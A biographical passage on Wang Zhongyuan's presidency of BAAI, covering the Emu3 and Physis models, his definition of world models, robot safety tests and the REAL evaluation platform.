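Wang uses the term "BAAI model" to mean that the institute takes on research at an early, uncertain stage and hands it to companies once it is ready for the market. The researchers may go with it. He sums this up with a Chinese saying, 功成不必在我, which means roughly that success need not be one's own. In return, he said, the companies bring BAAI new research funds and become its partners. He didn't explain whether the money comes from shares, licences or donations.

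BAAI made its name with research on pure language models, but in June 2026 Wang said that it no longer did any, according to 界面新闻's *专访智源王仲远* (2026). Companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot AI had taken over that work, and BAAI was moving on to models of the physical world.

BAAI's approach also depends on replacing people who leave. Wang told reporters that BAAI gives important jobs to young researchers regardless of title or seniority. Early in 2026, he had a boxed lunch with two of them, and one, Chen Boyuan, drew a design for a new model on a whiteboard. They decided almost immediately to build it. Chen became head of a BAAI research centre at 22, while he was still an undergraduate. Few universities could appoint anyone that quickly, but such quick decisions get less scrutiny than a committee would give them. Wang said that BAAI plans its general direction more slowly, with all its core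 technical staff meeting at least twice a year to discuss where AI is going.

He compares BAAI with OpenAI, which also started as a non-profit with a board above its chief executive. He says OpenAI then turned to business, while BAAI produced companies instead. The comparison has some merit, because training large models became too expensive for a small non-profit and both institutions had to respond. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money and keep its researchers and models together, while BAAI stayed a non-profit and let outside companies raise the money. But his comparison leaves out an important difference in funding: OpenAI started with private donations, whereas BAAI had the Beijing government's support and so was under less pressure to find investors.

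Wang admits that BAAI has limited resources. He said universities have plenty of talented people and companies have plenty of money, and BAAI has to find its place between them. When 贝壳财经 asked what he had learned as president, he said the most important thing was to let go, and not to insist that talented people stay. BAAI probably had little choice, because it would have struggled to match the shares and computing power that a successful start-up can offer, and many of these people might have left anyway.

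He and Huang also describe the institute's purpose a little differently. For Huang, the start-ups are a by-product, and BAAI's aim is to be one of the best AI institutes in the world. Wang said BAAI's greatest success would be to become a place where young people grow, and he hopes people will one day call it a cradle of Chinese AI talent, as they do Microsoft Research Asia. BAAI's official goals from around 2021 include both ideas. It wanted to be among the world's top three AI research institutions within ten years of its founding, and to help make Beijing a leading centre for AI by 2028. Handing researchers and projects to local companies helps with the second goal but can make the first harder to reach.

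## What has he done and argued as president?

Since Wang took over, BAAI has moved from models that handle text and pictures to models meant to guide robots. He helps choose the direction and presents the results, while research teams, some led by people in their twenties, build the models.

### Emu3

BAAI released Emu3 on 21 October 2024, in Wang's first year as president. It is a native multimodal model, meaning one trained from the start on several kinds of data, in this case text, images and video. Emu3 generates and describes images by predicting the next token, as a language model does with text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Most image generators at the time used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and programs that described images usually joined a separate image reader to a language model. *Emu3* (2024), the preprint, explains how the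 researchers turned images into tokens.

A program called a tokenizer in effect divides a picture into squares of 8 × 8 pixels and replaces each square with the closest match from a fixed list of 32,768 codes, or tokens. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens. Each token takes 15 bits, so the picture shrinks from about 786 kilobytes to under 8. In video, the same number of tokens covers four frames. A decoder turns the tokens back into pixels, with some loss of detail.

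The researchers then wrote each training example as one long line: a caption, a note of the picture's size, and the picture's tokens row by row. The model, which has 8 billion parameters, guesses each token from those before it. Training adjusts the parameters to make this total as small as possible:

L = −Σ wₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, P is the probability the model gave it, and wₜ is 1 for text and 0.5 for pictures. If the model gave the right token a 50% chance, the penalty is 0.69 for a text token and 0.35 for a picture token. At 1%, the penalties are 4.6 and 2.3. The researchers halved the weight for pictures because pictures have so many tokens, but one picture still has about twenty times the weight of a 100-token caption.

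The model draws a picture by continuing from a caption. It can also describe a picture by continuing from it in text, which the researchers taught it by putting some captions after their pictures in training. It can continue a video too, but it can take in only 131,072 tokens at once, which is 128 frames of this size, or about five seconds at 24 frames a second.

| Test of pictures made from text | Emu3 | SDXL | DALL-E 3 |
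|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (objects, colours, numbers) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| DPG-Bench (long descriptions) | 80.6 | 74.7 | 83.5 |

Human judges, three for each of 100 prompts, also rated Emu3 above SDXL, the main open diffusion model it competed with, and level with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Part of Emu3's lead over SDXL on GenEval may come from the prompts, since another model expanded the short ones for Emu3 and DALL-E 3 but apparently not for SDXL. Stable Diffusion 3 had already scored 0.74 on the same test, so Emu3 was not the best image generator of its time, but it showed that one simple method could compete with specialised systems. Wang made roughly this claim at the launch, when he called next-token prediction "a powerful paradigm for multimodal models", according to Xinhua's *Chinese developer launches multimodal model unifying video, image, text* (2024).

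*Nature* later published the work as "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models". 董 dates this to January 2026 and Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* to February, perhaps because the paper appeared online before print. The results above come from the preprint, so the figures in *Nature* may differ.

The Emu3 preprint lists Wang as one of three senior leads. He didn't run the team himself; he told reporters that its head was under thirty at the time. Emu3 contains nothing like the graph of common-sense facts that he recommended in 2018.

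### From Emu3.5 to Physis

BAAI released Emu3.5 on 30 October 2025, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026). The team used the same method but trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens, mostly frames and speech transcripts from internet videos. Unlike a captioned photograph, a how-to video shows what happens next and often explains why. *Emu3.5* (2025), credited to the "Emu3.5 Team", calls the result a world model that predicts "the next state across vision and language".

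A world model predicts how its surroundings will change. Emu3.5 did this only for what can be seen or described in text. Wang said that the Emu models had left out sound and movement, and that a robot needs to predict the effects of its own actions. At the start of 2026, BAAI formally began work on a model of the physical world. It drew on its multimodal and robotics teams and brought in young researchers, including Chen Boyuan and Wang Pengwei.

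Wang presented the first two results on 12 June 2026:

- Physis-v0.1 is meant to be a general model that others can adapt for robots, factories or scientific simulation. It turns video, depth measurements, 3D shapes and touch into tokens that stand for physical states, and predicts the next state instead of the next image, according to 钛媒体.
- RoboBrain Orca is meant to be a robot's brain. From one prediction it produces a line of reasoning in words, an image of what should happen next and a movement. BAAI intends it for work in warehouses and hotels.

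Wang showed reporters early results from Physis, including realistic refraction of light and a clock that still told the right time after the camera had turned away and back. These examples are weak evidence because the developer chose them, and the model was still in training. Wang said it was at a very early stage, which was why BAAI had numbered it 0.1. He said the project might fail, and that in two years he might be telling the same reporters what BAAI had got wrong.

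BAAI followed it on 24 November with Physis-v1.0-preview, a fairly small model of nearly 2 billion parameters. The team trained it on 1.2 million hours of recordings to predict what follows from an action. 东方财富网's *智源推出REAL平台，构建物理AI真实智能“标尺”* (2026) reports that the model can control a robot hand with 20 independent movements after a little extra training, and that factories and chipmakers already use the model. By BAAI's count, Physis came first on 11 measures.

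### Is video generation a world model?

Wang says firmly that it is not. A video generator can produce a herd of flying pigs, which is fun to watch, but the same lack of realism is dangerous in a machine that has to act. He said a robot that can't tell the real from the imaginary might think it was Iron Man.

He defines a world model as one that predicts the next physical state. China Youth Daily reported his example of a sealed bottle of water and a full cup of coffee near the edge of a table. People know that the bottle will land with a thud and the coffee will go everywhere, so they handle the two differently. Wang set four requirements for a model with this kind of understanding:

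- It must get the physics right, including gravity, fluids and light.
- It must connect actions to their results, such as what follows from leaving the lid off.
- It must stay consistent over time. If the camera turns away from a clock for twenty seconds, the clock should be twenty seconds later when it turns back.
- It must work for many tasks, not just for one demonstration.

By this standard he finds all four of the current approaches lacking.

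| What the model is built around | Examples | Wang's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Gemini; models that turn images and instructions into robot movements | It learns the world as words describe it |
| Pixels | OpenAI's Sora, ByteDance's Seedance | It learns how things look, partly from films that ignore physics |
| 3D structure | Marble, from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs | The shape of a thing is not its physical state |
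| Compressed visual features | JEPA, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun | A change in these features is not a change in the physics |

BAAI is trying a fifth approach, which combines the first and the last. The model compresses words, images and other data into one shared internal code, called a latent space, and separate decoders turn that code into language, pictures or movements. 邱 compares the latent space to scratch paper on which the robot makes all its notes. Wang told 钛媒体 that BAAI wasn't yet calling this a separate category because the method didn't fully work.

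The flying pigs are the weakest part of his argument. People can imagine a flying pig without believing that pigs fly, so a model that draws one on request may still have learned that they don't. The clock and the coffee cup are better tests because they require a model to predict what would really happen next.

OpenAI took the opposing view when it presented Sora in 2024 as a "world simulator". To predict a video of a falling glass, a model has to capture something about how glass falls, so a large enough model trained on enough video might learn physics. Wang accepts part of this argument. He considers video the easiest kind of data to collect in bulk and says that researchers have not yet extracted most of the physics in it, but he disagrees that predicting pixels is the way to do so.

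BAAI has not used the term consistently either. In 2024 it called Emu3 a world model, although Emu3 generates video by predicting picture tokens and does not model actions. In June 2026 Wang also said that "world action models", which combine video prediction with robot movement, were not true world models. Five months later BAAI released Innata-0, a robot system built around a world action model. The system adds a component for interpreting the scene and a program that plans and recovers from mistakes. These additions may answer his objection, but BAAI still used a label he had criticised.

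LeCun disagrees with Wang for a different reason. He told BAAI's conference in June 2023 that language models could not plan, reason or understand the physical world, and he wants machines to learn mainly by watching and interacting. Wang agrees that language models have limits, but argues that language contains what people have learned about the physical world and that a model without language would lack that knowledge.

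Recent results support Wang on this point, but they may also weaken the case for BAAI's approach. General models built around language, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, have become much better at planning for robots, and in November journalists asked him whether specialised models were still necessary. He told 界面新闻 that a general model could take minutes or even tens of minutes over a task, and that a brief network fault could stop a production line and cost tens of millions of yuan. He had not seen Astra running on any production line. These are good reasons not to put it in a factory now, but speed, cost and reliability may all improve. Proof that such models can't understand physics would be a stronger defence of BAAI's approach.

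### When does he expect general AI?

Wang had already cut his estimate of the time needed to reach general AI from decades to a few years because of ChatGPT. In an interview that 贝壳财经 published on 30 November 2026, he said that general AI might arrive to some degree within a year or two, or might already be here. He cited models' current abilities in programming, mathematics and science.

He meant mostly work that a computer can do on its own. He thinks AI still needs much more development in the physical world, where a robot also has to control a body, predict what its movements will do, and learn new tasks quickly, cheaply and safely. He thinks machines have more or less passed the Turing test, in which they try to convince people in conversation that they are human. No robot has passed the coffee test, which requires it to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

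He compares world models today with deep learning in 2012, when neural networks could do particular tasks well but ChatGPT was still ten years away. He told 界面新闻 in June that the gap might be three to five years this time, while Beijing Daily reported five to ten. The first forecast may refer to a breakthrough and the second to a change in the whole field, but neither is precise enough to check easily.

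### Robot safety

Wang's main point about safety is that harm done by software can sometimes be repaired, while harm in the physical world may be irreversible. A robot that brings an old person a glass of water has to know whether the water is scalding and whether it will spill. He says a non-profit institute should study such limits before companies do, and he promised 贝壳财经 that a set of safety tests and standards would come out at an event the following month.

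BAAI delivered first versions of both on 24 November. The tests, called Embodied-SafeWorld, consist of 21,600 cases covering nine types of risk. The standard is a white paper on what BAAI calls 人感安全, roughly "human-sense safety". Li Chaozhuo, who heads BAAI's centre for trustworthy AI, explained that robot safety had mostly meant avoiding collisions and dropped objects, but a robot can move perfectly and still hurt someone. The white paper therefore focuses on whether an action harms people. It is a BAAI proposal, not yet an official standard.

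CCTV News described one of the tests. A language model writes a dangerous instruction, in this case to lay the cord of a desk lamp across a burning candle. The robot's model reasons about the instruction and produces a video of what it would do. One model did nothing, while another laid the cord neatly over the flame and scored zero. People and other models score the responses.

Testing on video avoids real fires, but it can't show whether the robot would act the same way in a real room. A robot that never moved would also pass this question, so the safety score is useful only alongside a score for completing tasks.

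BAAI researchers have also found that AI agents could help someone search for and obtain harmful proteins. In June 2026, BAAI said it would soon publish a report on this.

### The REAL platform

The safety tests are part of REAL, a platform for judging whether physical AI (AI that acts in the material world) works outside the laboratory. Wang said that a model with a 90% success rate on a published ranking might succeed 10% of the time in a real workplace. Some robots overheated within an hour, and some companies had to rebuild their production lines for them.

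REAL has 158 measures in five areas: basic intelligence, learning, living alongside people, safety and practical use. At the launch, BAAI published four rankings, which 智东西 reported.

| Ranking | Test | Winner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models | 16 models, 1,113 questions | Kling 4.0 | 53.3 |
| Reasoning for robots | 30 models, 13,262 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | 75.0 |
| Robot control in simulation | 10 models, 98 tasks | Pi0.5 | 59.8 |
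| Control of real robots | 10 models, 50 tasks | InternVLA-A1.5 | 66.6 |

General models took the first three places for reasoning, and the specialised robot model RynnBrain 1.1 came 18th with a score of 49.5. The models averaged 83.8 on scientific understanding but only 37.8 on short-term memory, which supports Wang's emphasis on consistency over time.

The institute's first ranking mainly compares video generators, although Wang had complained to Beijing Business Today in June that existing tests of world models concentrated on video generation. The winner, Kling, comes from his former employer, Kuaishou.

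REAL also includes four contests based on real jobs, which BAAI calls an Olympiad. Robots have to load mixed parcels into cages for the courier SF Express, show customers the features of a Geely car, sort and wash clothes for Haier, and move parts for TCL. BAAI counts the cost of setting up and running the robot as well as its success. Wang said the gold medals might go unclaimed for years, and compared the contests to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem.

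Wang presents BAAI as a neutral judge. The field needs one, since even he said he often couldn't tell which rankings to trust. But BAAI also develops robot models and helped create Galbot, which sells robots. Its judgments would be more convincing if outsiders could repeat its tests. Gao Dahui leads the evaluation team, so Wang's role was again mainly to set the aim and explain it.

### Open source, US sanctions and his present post

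BAAI gives away much of what it makes. By June 2026 it had released more than 200 open models, which had been downloaded over a billion times, according to 沈. Downloads aren't a count of users, because programs often download the same model repeatedly.

Version 2.1 of BAAI's FlagOS software lets developers run a model on 32 chips from 18 makers without rewriting it for each one. This matters more in China than elsewhere because American export rules limit which Nvidia chips Chinese buyers can get. BAAI has had another reason to want alternatives since March 2025, when the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to sell it goods covered by the export rules.

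Wang was still president of BAAI at the end of November 2026, according to CCTV News and 贝壳财经. Neither mentions a post outside the institute.
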